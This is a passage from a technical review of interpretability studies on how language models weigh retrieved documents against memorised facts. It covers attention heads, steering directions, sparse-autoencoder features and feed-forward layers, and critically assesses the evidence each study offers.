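Most current chat models have a decoder but no separate encoder, and each token position can draw only on earlier ones. If the document comes before the question, as it often does, its vectors can't depend on the question. The model can therefore use the question to determine the document's relevance only once it reaches the question, and attention must then bring the answer to the final position. ATLAS's encoder, by contrast, processes the document and question together. ATLAS was also trained on documents of varying quality, which may have taught it when to ignore them. Farahani and Johansson accept that ordinary models without such training may behave differently.

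In *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) ran causal tracing on two decoder-only models, Llama-2 7B and Phi-2, with about 1,200 factual prompts. Without a document, the last token of the question's subject had a strong effect on the answer, as earlier work on memory had found. Adding a document reduced that effect about tenfold in Llama-2 and 35-fold in Phi-2. Blocking attention from the subject to the final token lowered the answer's probability by 20–25% without a document and by less than 5% with one.

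They conclude that the models used the document as a shortcut and relied minimally on memory. But the documents seem to have supported the same answers as the models' memory, so the models had two ways to reach each answer. Damaging one would have little effect even if the models normally used both. The experiment is good evidence that a document can supply an answer by itself, but it doesn't show which source the models would follow if the two disagreed.

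When a model reasons in writing, information from the prompt can also reach the answer through the written reasoning. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) examines how Qwen and Gemma models count items scattered through a long prompt. As the models wrote each line of their reasoning, certain attention heads fetched the next item. Removing those heads raised the failure rate by 100 percentage points in both models, although removing random heads from the same layers also raised it by 37 and 57 points. The models then took the final count from their written list.

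In a model that reasons before answering, a document can affect the answer by changing the reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) reports that the right evidence helped more when the model had access to it during reasoning than when it was available only at the point of answering. A causal trace that measures only the document's direct effect on the first word of output would miss this route.

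### Finding the right fact and copying it

A document often contains several dates, so a model has to find the right one before copying it. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) separated finding from copying in four Gemma and Llama models. In a typical prompt, box R contains a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy. The contents of R and S are then swapped, and the model has to say what is in R. To answer "sock", the model needs the fact's address (the second box in the original list) and its content (the sock).

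Oh and Demberg first patched hidden states at each position on 300 prompts. The word "sock" affected the answer directly from the position where the prompt first mentioned it. Information about the boxes affected the answer indirectly, through the swap sentence and the question. The models apparently kept the original list after the swap and determined which entry to read when they processed the question, rather than rewriting the whole list.

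Path patching, which changes only the connection between two components, then narrowed the 672 attention heads of Gemma 2 9B to 38. When averages replaced the outputs of all other heads, the model still chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

To find the heads that select the address, Oh and Demberg copied attention patterns from a second prompt, in which the answer was the first object in the list instead of the second. Doing this for one group of 17 heads raised the score for "rabbit", the first object in the original prompt, by 6.79. As a control, they copied the heads' attention patterns from a prompt with different objects but the same address, which raised the score of that prompt's object, an egg, by only 0.26. The heads had redirected the model to another entry in the list without copying the other prompt's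 content.

The control was easy to pass because an attention pattern determines only where a head copies from, and the original prompt did not mention an egg. The 6.79 result is better evidence. For comparison, the same patch on the 11 heads that retrieve the object raised rabbit's score by 2.17, so these heads may also help determine the address.

Another experiment more clearly separated the effect of attention to the box names from the effect of attention to the objects. Attention heads weight earlier positions by comparing a query vector at the current position with key vectors at those positions. Oh and Demberg altered the keys so that the 17 heads would favour a different entry. Altering the keys of the box names moved attention but changed the answer scores by only 0.04. Altering the keys of the objects moved attention by a similar amount and changed the scores by 4.35. Evidently,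 attention to a box's name doesn't help unless the model also reads the object.

In the other models, the effects were much weaker for Gemma 3 12B, and the keys mattered far more than the queries for the Llama models. The task was also very simple, with single-word objects and one swap. The set of 38 heads may leave out backup components.

The boxes in this study were invented, so no model could have memorised their contents, and the study can't show how a stored answer interferes. It does suggest how a model could fail to use evidence even without that interference. If a passage lists the start dates of several housing schemes, a model might encode them all correctly but copy the wrong one because it selected the wrong internal address.

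### Graphs of right and wrong answers

Patching tests one place at a time. An attribution graph instead estimates how strongly every part of the computation behind one answer influences every later part. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the technique. Building a graph takes four steps:

1. Replace each feed-forward layer with a transcoder, a substitute trained to imitate it using many simple units, only a few of which are active at once.
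2. Run the prompt, then freeze the attention patterns and the factors by which the model rescales its vectors. The rest of the calculation is now linear, which means that contributions simply add up.
3. Calculate how much each active unit contributes to each later unit and to the score of the answer.
4. Add up these contributions by token, so that the nodes of the graph are words in the prompt and the answer, and its edges show how strongly one word influenced another.

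For step 3, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a calculation that can be written as

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \,(d_s \cdot g_t)$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of unit $s$, $d_s$ is the vector it adds to the residual stream, and $g_t$ is the gradient, which measures how strongly the target $t$ responds to a small change in the stream. If $a_s$ is 2 and $d_s \cdot g_t$ is 0.5, the unit contributes 1.

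Guo, Lin and colleagues applied the technique to RAG in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026). They had Llama-3 8B Instruct answer questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, a similar dataset, writing out its reasoning. Another language model graded the answers. For each dataset, they built graphs for 500 right and 500 wrong answers.

The right answers had deeper graphs, meaning that the longest chain of influence had more steps. The tokens in these graphs also had more connections, and influence was spread more evenly instead of running through one dominant token. Right answers drew more on the middle layers (about 8 to 18), while wrong ones drew more on the early layers. Guo and colleagues found similar differences in Qwen3 8B. They interpret the deeper, more distributed graphs as a sign that the model combined its evidence properly.

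Other explanations are possible. The two sets are equal in size, but they come from different questions, and Guo and colleagues did not match them for difficulty or length. Longer reasoning has more tokens for a chain to pass through, so the graphs might partly reflect how much the model wrote. The prompts also contained whatever the search returned, so some wrong answers may have been retrieval failures.

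In a further test, Guo and colleagues gave the model 667 MuSiQue questions, each with both supporting and distracting passages, so that no evidence was missing. When the model answered correctly, the words of the question influenced one another more, especially in the first eight layers. When it answered wrongly, the question had a stronger direct influence on the answer words that matched the retrieved text. They conclude that the model often relied on text that resembled the question before it had interpreted the question.

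One question was which character the singer of a certain song played in the film *Country Strong*. The model correctly identified the singer, Tim McGraw, but answered with his name instead of the character's, James Canter.

Guo and colleagues trace many failures to too much surface reliance on the document, which is almost the reverse of the right to buy error, in which the model ignored its document. A model with this problem would gain little from training to trust documents more. Adjusting attention based on their diagnosis improved accuracy, which gives the diagnosis some causal support. However, they did not ask the questions without documents, so they can't tell how many of the wrong answers were also stored answers. Their main measure also tracks influence from the question to words that the answer shares with the document, which only indirectly indicates how much the document contributed.

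### Unnatural states, backup routes and short documents

A patch can put a model into a state that no real prompt would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural states fill a circle of radius 1, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A patch that takes the first number from one state and the second from the other produces (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Later layers may ignore the difference or respond in a way they never do on real prompts. Copying a whole vector from a real run avoids this problem, but its combination with neighbouring states can still be unnatural, as when one layer receives "Milan" while everything around it comes from a document about Stockholm.

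It is hard to say how often this misleads researchers. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models that ordinary test prompts never activated, then checked which patches succeeded only because of them. The distance between a patched vector and the nearest natural one was a poor predictor of which patches did. In unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on units working outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one grammar task, but only with a method that searches for an effective direction after researchers have excluded the one the model uses. The risk seems greater for patches that researchers optimise to produce an effect than for vectors copied straight from another run. Liu and Chen's check can miss unnatural combinations of individually normal values.

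Removing a component can understate its importance if other components compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed an attention layer from the middle of the model, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this apparent repair comes from components that were already opposing the main signal before the removal. In four instruction-tuned models judging whether statements were true, they found components that opposed the signal less as it weakened. Suppose a head adds 5 to an answer's score and another component responds by subtracting 2. Removing the head also removes that subtraction, so the score falls by only 3.

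Patching in the direction Farahani and Johansson used can instead miss heads that work only together with others, because patching one such head alone may have no effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2, including some that detect repeated words. Their effects were near zero when patched in this direction.

Attribution graphs are limited by their linear approximation. A transcoder imitates its layer imperfectly, so the graph needs extra nodes for the error. A more serious limit for RAG is that the graph holds attention patterns fixed. It can trace a date after a head has copied it from a passage, but it can't explain why the head attended to that passage and not another, which is the choice Oh and Demberg studied.

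Short templates are another weakness, because models can treat a one-sentence contradiction quite differently from a realistic document. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after instruction tuning. When a single sentence contradicted a known fact, Llama-3.2-3B followed it 67.5% of the time before tuning and 26.3% after. When a fuller passage made the same false claim, the figures were 98.3% and 95.4%. Yet the single sentence is much easier to trace, since patching works best when two prompts line up token by token. The study used only one-token answers, and it mapped the connections between components only for the single-sentence prompts, which the tuned model usually rejected.

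## Attention heads and directions that favour the document or memory

When a document conflicts with a model's memory, something in the model has to determine which one the answer follows. Researchers have looked for it in individual attention heads that favour one source, and in directions in the hidden states that switch the model between the two.

### How one head favours an answer

At the end of the right to buy prompt, a single head's direct contribution to 1980's lead over 1979 is

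$$D = (w_{1980} - w_{1979}) \cdot \sum_j \alpha_j \, W x_j$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the head's attention weight on position $j$, $x_j$ is the hidden state there, and $W$ is the head's learned matrix.

Suppose the head puts 0.7 of its weight on "1980" and 0.3 on the scheme's name. Its matrix turns the state at "1980" into a vector that favours 1980 by 3. It turns the state at the scheme's name, where earlier layers have already added the stored date, into a vector that favours 1979 by 2. The head's net contribution to 1980 over 1979 is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.5, so it favours the document. If the weights were swapped, the contribution would be 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.5, and the same head would favour memory.

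A head can also favour 1979 without recalling it. This happens when the head attends to "1980", the document's answer, and its matrix turns the state there into a vector that lowers 1980's score.

### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy from long prompts. They hid a sentence in unrelated text and asked a question that the model could answer only from that sentence. Each time the model wrote a token from the sentence, they checked whether a head's largest attention weight fell on the same token in the prompt. A head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens for which this happened:

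$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{\text{tokens the head attended to most as the model wrote them}}{\text{tokens in the hidden sentence}}$$

A head that matches 3 tokens of a 10-token sentence scores 0.3. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model and called any head above 0.1 a retrieval head. 3–6% of heads exceeded this threshold, and 45–73% scored zero. The scores changed little after chat training or training on longer texts, and each base model's scores correlated above 0.8 with those of its variants. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses this method to detect retrieval heads.

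Masking the top 50 heads, about 5% of the total, cut every tested model's score on the hidden-sentence task below 50%, while masking random heads lowered scores much less. On questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads lowered Mistral-7B's F1 by up to 23.1%.

The models also sometimes failed without any masking. When they made up an answer, the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the prompt, which carries little information. An integration failure could happen this way, with the passage's positions encoding the date but no head copying it to the position where the model writes its answer. Wu and colleagues chose sentences that the models could not know from training, so the test can't show whether a stored answer makes this failure more likely.

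*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the retrieval score counts only word-for-word copying, so it can overlook heads that find evidence by its meaning. The score also depends only on attention, so a head that attends to "1980" but makes the model less likely to output it could wrongly qualify as a retrieval head.

Having the right retrieval heads may not be enough either. In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025) trained some models on real data and others on artificial data to use long prompts. The models trained on artificial data did better the more closely their retrieval heads matched those of the models trained on real data, but they could share most of those heads and still do worse than the models trained on real data.

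### Heads that push towards one source

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, calculated each attention head's direct contribution when a prompt gave the wrong capital for a country. Among the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B, they identified one "memory head" that consistently favoured the real capital and one "in-context head" that favoured the capital in the prompt.

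Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 raised the share of answers that gave the prompt's capital from 26% to 86%, and cut the share that gave the real one from 43% to 4%. The negative multiplier reverses the head's output, which may have a larger effect than removing it. Pushing the model towards memory was harder, as strengthening the same head raised the share of real capitals only from 43% to 50%.

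On a dataset covering many kinds of fact, the same intervention on the memory head made both the stored and the document answers less common and produced more invalid replies, so the head did not work as a general switch between the two. The words it promotes most strongly are mainly geographical, so it may just supply place names.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, found a different kind of head, which favours the stored answer by suppressing the competing answer in the prompt. Their prompts had the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small scored the prompt's answer (here, "Google") above the stored one ("Apple") in 96% of cases. Two of its 144 heads supplied about 70% of the total push towards the stored answer. They attended to "Google" and lowered its score, but did little to raise the score of "Apple". Removing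 both heads reduced the share of stored answers from 4.1% to 0.7%.

When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these two heads' attention to the document's answer by 5, the stored answer won 50% of the time instead of 4%. In Pythia-6.9B, changing three heads raised this share from 30% to 50%. More attention to the document's answer made the models less likely to give it. An integration failure may therefore also occur because the model finds the evidence and then suppresses it. But lowering the score of the document's answer, "Google", would help every other word, not just the stored answer, "Apple", so describing these heads as recalling a stored fact is misleading.

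### Removing heads to change the answer

Jin, Cao and colleagues made the strongest case for specialised attention heads in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024). They tested eight older models, from GPT-2 XL to LLaMA2-13B, on capital cities that each model knew.

Researchers traced the flow of information in GPT-2 XL by blocking attention from the final token to other parts of the prompt. Information from the question reached the final token first, and information about candidate answers followed in later layers. When the model answered from memory, blocking attention to the country's name in the document made the stored answer less likely. A document that mentions France may therefore help a model recall Paris, even if it says the capital is Rome.

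To score individual heads, Jin and colleagues used path patching:

1. They ran the prompt with the false capital, Rome, and saved every head's output.
2. They ran it again with a placeholder instead of "Rome" and saved the outputs again.
3. They repeated the original run with every head held at its output from step 1, except for one head, which received its output from step 2.

The head's score is the amount by which the document answer's lead in probability shrinks:

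$$S = \big[P(\text{Rome}) - P(\text{Paris})\big]_{\text{original}} - \big[P(\text{Rome}) - P(\text{Paris})\big]_{\text{patched}}$$

If the lead falls from 0.30 to 0.10, the score is 0.20 and the head supports the document. A negative score means the head works against the document. To favour the document, Jin and colleagues set the outputs of the heads with the most negative scores to zero. They used a similar score to choose which heads to remove in order to favour memory.

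On questions about capitals, removing some heads raised the share of stored answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, averaged over the eight models, and removing others raised the share of document answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. The table shows results for three models, in percent. All the removed heads were chosen using capitals, so the rows on continents test whether the heads' roles carry over to another kind of fact.

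| Model and facts | Stored answers, all heads | Stored answers, heads removed | Document answers, all heads | Document answers, heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, capitals | 59.2 | 97.9 | 40.8 | 68.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, continents | 41.5 | 53.1 | 58.5 | 66.7 |
| GPT-J, capitals | 37.5 | 93.3 | 62.5 | 99.3 |
| GPT-J, continents | 43.2 | 75.1 | 56.8 | 64.9 |
| LLaMA2-7B, capitals | 46.3 | 98.1 | 53.7 | 97.4 |
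| LLaMA2-7B, continents | 30.9 | 90.5 | 69.1 | 99.4 |

The heads' roles transferred well in LLaMA2-7B but poorly in GPT-2 XL. The transfer is better evidence for general memory and context heads than Yu and colleagues had, although every fact in the table is still geographical.

Suppressing memory also didn't always make the model use the document. For GPT-J on continents, removing memory heads reduced stored answers from 43.2% to 8.0% but raised document answers by only 8 points. About 27% of the answers then matched neither source.

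### Heads that change sides

Jin and colleagues used one-sentence contradictions to find their heads. Li and colleagues, who built ParaConflict, tested whether heads keep their roles when the false claim appears in a coherent paragraph. They removed heads from Gemma-2b one at a time and measured the change in each answer's probability. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the document answer in one-sentence conflicts.

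| Layer and head | Document answer, one sentence | Document answer, paragraph | Stored answer, one sentence | Stored answer, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

The last two heads changed sides. Removing them helped the document when it was one sentence and helped memory when it was a paragraph. (Li and colleagues call all four "context heads", but under Jin and colleagues' definition, heads whose removal helps the document would be memory heads.)

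They explain the reversal by proposing that one head can serve both sources, and they illustrate this with a two-layer transformer that has one head per layer. The second head's scores for the two answers are proportional to

$$\text{document: } e^{C_1} C_3, \qquad \text{stored: } e^{C_2} C_4$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ set how strongly the second head attends to the document's answer and to the subject of the question. $C_3$ and $C_4$ set how strongly it turns each into an answer. With made-up values of $C_1 = 2$ and $C_2 = C_3 = C_4 = 1$, the scores are 7.4 for the document and 2.7 for memory, so the head looks like a context head. But it depends on the first-layer head to find the document's answer. If a researcher removes the first head, the $C_1$ term drops out, the document's score falls to 1, and the second head favours memory. Removing both heads because both looked like context heads would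 therefore also destroy recall from memory.

This could also explain why the effects of removing several heads don't add up. Li and colleagues ranked heads whose individual removal helped the stored answer, then removed the top-ranked heads together in paragraph conflicts. The true answer's probability was 0.03 with all heads in place, 0.12 without the top head, 0.24 without the top three and 0.14 without the top ten. Path patching would not predict the fall from 0.24 to 0.14, because it scores each head while the others are frozen. When heads are actually removed, the remaining heads receive different inputs and can behave differently.

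The evidence for role reversal is narrower than the claim, since the table covers four heads in one small model, on one kind of fact. Li and colleagues also removed whole layers or parts of layers, and found that nearly every removal made the stored answer less likely when there was no conflict and more likely when a false paragraph contradicted it. Some of that pattern is unavoidable, because Gemma-2b gave the right capital 94.1% of the time without a false document and 1.1% of the time against a false paragraph, so a removal could hardly raise the first figure or lower the second.

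Head removal also sometimes worked despite role reversal. When Li and colleagues applied Jin and colleagues' method to Gemma-2b, correct answers on capitals rose from 15.1% to 64.3% when the prompt contained a false sentence, and from 1.1% to 88.1% when it contained a false paragraph. The method failed on book authors, where correct answers stayed at zero when the prompt contained a false paragraph. Even with no conflict, accuracy on authors fell from 73.0% to 33.3%, so the removed heads evidently had other functions.

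Length and coherence alone may not determine a head's role. LLaMA2-7B gave the capital it had memorized 95.5% of the time in Jin and colleagues' tests, where a document-style text contradicted that answer, but never in Li and colleagues' tests with false paragraphs. Differences in the passages or the form of the question must have strongly affected the answers, and a head's role could depend on the same details.

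Some heads strongly favour one source on a particular kind of prompt, and a few may do so more generally. Using only facts about capitals, Li and colleagues selected heads that pushed the same way with no conflict, with a false sentence and with a false paragraph. Intervening on a handful of these heads also worked on facts about books, companies and athletes. The evidence doesn't support a fixed division of a model's heads into memory heads and context heads, or the assumption that removing more heads of one type always has a larger effect.

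### A direction that selects the source

A signal earlier in the model might determine which answer the heads promote. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, searched for one using pairs of prompts that differed only in an instruction. For example, both prompts might contain a passage claiming that the capital of France is London and ask for the capital, but one would tell the model to ignore the passage and the other to follow only the passage.

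They measured pair accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the model answers both Paris under the first instruction and London under the second. A model that always followed the passage would get half of the individual answers right but have a pair accuracy of zero. After they trained the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 examples, its pair accuracy was around 90% or higher.

To find the layers that used the instruction, they copied attention outputs at the final token from one prompt of a pair into the other. Copying the outputs of layers 12–16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction, but the document answer remained improbable until after layer 24. This model therefore seems to select a source first and retrieve the corresponding answer in later layers, rather than producing two complete answers that compete until one outweighs the other. A model trained to obey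 an explicit instruction may, however, handle conflicts differently from other models.

Minder and colleagues then looked for a single direction, a vector $u$ of length 1, that carried the choice in the hidden state $h$ after layer 16. They trained $u$ so that swapping only the part of $h$ along it, between the two prompts of a pair, would also swap the answers. With $u$ fixed, they could remove the instruction from the prompt and set the choice directly:

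$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + c\,u$$

The formula replaces the current value along $u$ with $c$. If $h = (2, 5)$, $u = (1, 0)$ and $c = -6$, the new state is $(-6, 5)$. They used $c = 6$ to select the document and $c = -6$ to select memory.

Without any instruction in the prompt, this gave the trained model a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% when the prompt included the instruction. The same direction gave 73% in the chat model before the extra training, which was higher than that model's accuracy with written instructions. In the base model, it gave 0% with no examples in the prompt but worked well with ten. The training therefore probably didn't create the direction from nothing. Minder and colleagues found directions with similar effects in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

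They also trained $u$ specifically to change answers, so it may work through pathways that the model doesn't normally use, as Liu and Chen found optimised interventions sometimes do. The transfer to models without the extra training makes this less likely. The direction worked best when the model could copy the answer straight from the passage, so it may work less well when the answer takes further reasoning.

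### From instructions to unprompted failures

In an ordinary RAG failure, nobody tells the model to ignore the document. Setting $c$ to 6 might change the answer from 1979 to 1980, but this would not show that a low value along $u$ had caused the error. The value might have been normal but outweighed by unusually strong recall in later layers. A large enough push towards the document could correct the answer in either case.

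Minder and colleagues report a correlation of 0.908 between a model's pair accuracy and the distance between its values along $u$ under the two instructions. This links the direction to following instructions. To test whether it is also linked to failures that occur without either instruction, researchers could measure $u \cdot h$ on uninstructed questions about equally familiar facts and check whether the value is lower when the model answers from memory.

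Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, began with the models' unprompted choices. They gave models passages with replaced answers, without telling them which source to use, and separated the cases in which a model followed the passage from those in which it answered from memory. They then compared the hidden states with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a very large set:

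$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i f_i$$

Each $f_i$ is the vector for one feature, $z_i$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Most of the $z_i$ are zero. Zhao and colleagues selected the features whose activity best predicted the model's choice. To favour the document, they raised the activity of features associated with following it towards their average in cases where the model had followed it, and reduced the activity of features associated with memory. If a document feature averages 3 in those cases, the method adds 2 when its current activity is 1 and nothing when it is 4. A preset factor then scales the whole change.

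The table shows the percentage of answers that matched each source on NQ-Swap, a set of passages with substituted names, before and after steering towards that source.

| Model | Document answers, before | Document answers, after | Stored answers, before | Stored answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 42.7 | 77.7 | 26.6 | 47.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.7 | 69.3 | 22.2 | 43.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 46.0 | 73.8 | 26.3 | 44.1 |

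In Llama-3-8B, the edits covered layers 13–16, close to the layers that Minder and colleagues identified in Llama-3.1-8B. This similarity in depth is weak evidence that both methods change the same signal. Comparing the vectors would be more informative.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, tested only questions on which a model had given the original answer even though the passage contained a different one. They found that many of the features selected by Zhao and colleagues' method did little, and that some single features worked better than the whole set. A much smaller selection (eight features in Gemma-2-9B) corrected 51–79% of the failures across three models and two datasets, compared with 43–70% for the larger set. When the passage didn't conflict with memory, accuracy fell from 99–100% but stayed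 at 95% or above.

The true correction rates may be somewhat higher, because Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-14B to judge answers against the replaced names, and Lee and colleagues found that judge models often reject answers that match a false reference.

In Gemma-2-9B, raising the most important feature made most heads in a later layer attend more to the document's answer. Steering may therefore work partly by changing what the heads attend to, so the directions and the heads could be parts of one mechanism. Ortu and colleagues' results show that more attention to an answer doesn't always make the model more likely to give it, but in this experiment the document answers did become more common.

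These experiments come closer to explaining unprompted failures than Minder and colleagues' direction does, because they use features that differ between the model's own successes and failures. But Zhang and colleagues set the strength of their intervention as a multiple of each feature's highest recorded activity, so it may exceed anything that occurs on a normal prompt. Zhao and colleagues' target levels are more natural, although their scaling factor can still overshoot. Reliably correcting a failure by restoring a feature only to its usual level would be better evidence that the feature's low level had caused the failure.

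## How feed-forward layers override retrieved evidence

When a model ranks the correct answer first in its middle layers but then gives a different one, Ma and colleagues attribute the change to the output of late feed-forward layers. A 2026 study of named and pictured buildings traces some failures to an earlier point, where the model recalls a stored fact that the document would normally suppress.

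### Feed-forward layers as a store of facts

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes the common view that feed-forward layers work as key–value memories. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, attribute this view to a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues and write a layer's output in the form

$$u = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = g(x \cdot k_i)$$

Here $x$ is the state entering the layer, the key $k_i$ is the pattern that unit $i$ detects, and the value $v_i$ is the vector the unit adds. The function $g$ turns the match between $x$ and the key into the activation $m_i$.

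In an example with invented numbers, the heads give 1980 a lead of 4 over 1979 at the token "year". A later layer has a unit whose key matches the start date of right to buy and whose value lowers that lead by 2 for each point of activation. If the unit's activation is 3, the layer adds 3 × (−2) = −6, so the lead becomes −2 and 1979 is about 7.4 times as probable as 1980. If the activation is 1, the lead is 4 − 2 = 2, and 1980 is more probable by the same ratio. The heads contribute 4 in both cases, so the answer changes only because the model recalls 1979 more strongly in the first.

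Some evidence for this view comes from editing models. ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022, changes the weights of a selected feed-forward layer so that the model gives a new answer to a factual question. Ma and colleagues show that such an edit amounts to adding a vector $\delta$ to the layer's output, which raises the new answer's score by about $w \cdot \delta$, where $w$ is that answer's vocabulary vector. But an edit could do this even in a layer that had never held the old fact. Successful edits therefore show that feed-forward output can decide an answer, but they are weaker evidence about where the original fact was stored.

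Other studies, summarised in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026), place the recall earlier in the prompt. In this account, feed-forward layers add facts about a subject at the words that name it, and attention heads at the end of the prompt later pick out the fact the question asks for. If so, 1979 would first appear at the words "right to buy", several tokens before "year".

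In ATLAS, feed-forward layers also helped carry the document's answer to the output, so a large contribution from them doesn't necessarily mean the model is recalling a fact from memory.

### ReDeEP's two scores

Sun and colleagues looked for differences inside Llama-2-7B between responses that are faithful to a correct document and responses that contradict it or add unsupported claims. They call the unfaithful responses hallucinations. They used RAGTruth, a dataset in which human annotators marked these responses. The tasks were answering questions, summarising news and turning structured data into prose.

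Their *external context score* measures how closely the text a head attends to resembles what the model is writing. For each new token $n$, they take the 10% of document tokens that receive most of the head's attention, a set $I$, and average the last-layer hidden states of those tokens. They then calculate the cosine similarity between that average and the new token's own last-layer state:

$$E_n^{l,h} = \cos\big(e,\; h_{L,n}\big), \qquad e = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{j \in I} h_{L,j}$$

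The *parametric knowledge score* measures how much feed-forward layer $l$ changes the model's prediction. It applies the logit lens just before and just after the layer and takes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

$$P_n^{l} = \mathrm{JSD}\big(p(h_{l-1} + a_l),\; p(h_l)\big)$$

Sun and colleagues averaged both scores over all the tokens in a response. Hallucinated responses had lower context scores than truthful ones in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads, and higher knowledge scores in the later feed-forward layers.

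They also estimated from each head's weights how strongly it tends to copy. Heads that tend to copy more strongly showed a larger gap in context score between truthful and hallucinated responses (a correlation of 0.41) and a closer link between the score and truthfulness (0.46). These correlations are across heads, so they don't measure how well either score predicts that a response is hallucinated.

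The name "parametric knowledge score" can mislead, because the score measures only how much a layer changes the prediction. The divergence is the same in both directions. If only two answers are possible and a layer lowers the probability of 1980 from 80% to 30%, the score is about 0.13. If the layer raises it from 30% to 80%, the score is the same. A layer with a high score could therefore have overridden the document or supported it.

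A low score doesn't rule out recall either. Sun and colleagues selected truthful responses that the model could also have produced without the document, and found lower knowledge scores than for hallucinated responses. The model may well have recalled the relevant facts it had in memory. But if attention had already made the right answer probable, a feed-forward layer that promoted the same answer would have changed its probability little.

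### The causal test and the lost evidence

To test whether these components affect the output, Sun and colleagues disturbed them while the model processed truthful responses. They replaced the attention scores of the 32 strongest copying heads with random numbers, and did the same to nearby heads in the same layers as a control. Separately, they made the output of the five feed-forward layers most closely linked to hallucination ten times larger, with neighbouring layers as the control. Both changes lowered the probability of the truthful responses more than the controls did.

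The result for the heads is fairly convincing, since random attention removes whatever the heads were copying. The result for the feed-forward layers is harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues chose layers with high knowledge scores in hallucinated responses. These layers normally change the prediction a lot, so amplifying them tenfold may do more damage than amplifying their neighbours, whatever they add. The test also measured only how improbable the truthful response became, not whether the model now favoured its stored answer or wrote nonsense.

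Sun and colleagues then examined whether a low context score arises because the heads fail to attend to the relevant text or because the model loses the information afterward. For hallucinated responses, they identified the document span that received the most attention while the model wrote the faulty statement. In 77.5% of cases, GPT-4o judged that this span could reveal the conflict. They conclude that the model more often loses information after attending to it than fails to attend to it.

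Wu and colleagues found instead that retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the prompt when a model made up an answer. The tasks may explain the difference, because most of a RAGTruth document is about the subject of the response, while Wu and colleagues used mostly unrelated text.

The 77.5% figure probably overestimates how often evidence was lost. GPT-4o was given the faulty statement and an explanation of the error before it judged the span, which may have made it more likely to find a connection. Some randomly chosen spans would also pass in a document on a single subject, so a baseline rate for them would help. Attending to the right span also doesn't prove that a head copied the right fact from it.

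The figure also doesn't show that feed-forward layers caused the loss. Sun and colleagues themselves suggest that attention heads could have caused it by suppressing what other heads had copied. Ortu and colleagues found two heads that do this in GPT-2. The feed-forward explanation relies on the knowledge scores and the amplification test, and both have the weaknesses described above.

### Later tests of the scores

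Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, repeated the analysis on a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, with questions about companies' financial reports. In hallucinated responses, context scores were again lower for every head, and knowledge scores were again higher in the later feed-forward layers. They did not find the same link between context scores and copying heads.

The repeated feed-forward result may have a cause other than memory. A model with 600 million parameters is unlikely to have memorised many figures from company reports, so it probably had few stored answers that could override the documents. Later layers might change the prediction more in hallucinated responses because the prediction is less certain there.

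Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) make this objection more generally in *LUMINA*. Sun and colleagues linked their scores to hallucination but never verified that the scores measure how much a model uses its document or its memory. A valid memory score should, for example, rise when researchers remove the document. Yeh and colleagues' own score, which measures how late a model's layers settle on the next word, did rise in all four models they tested. But attention can also change a prediction in late layers, so their score can't show that feed-forward layers are responsible.

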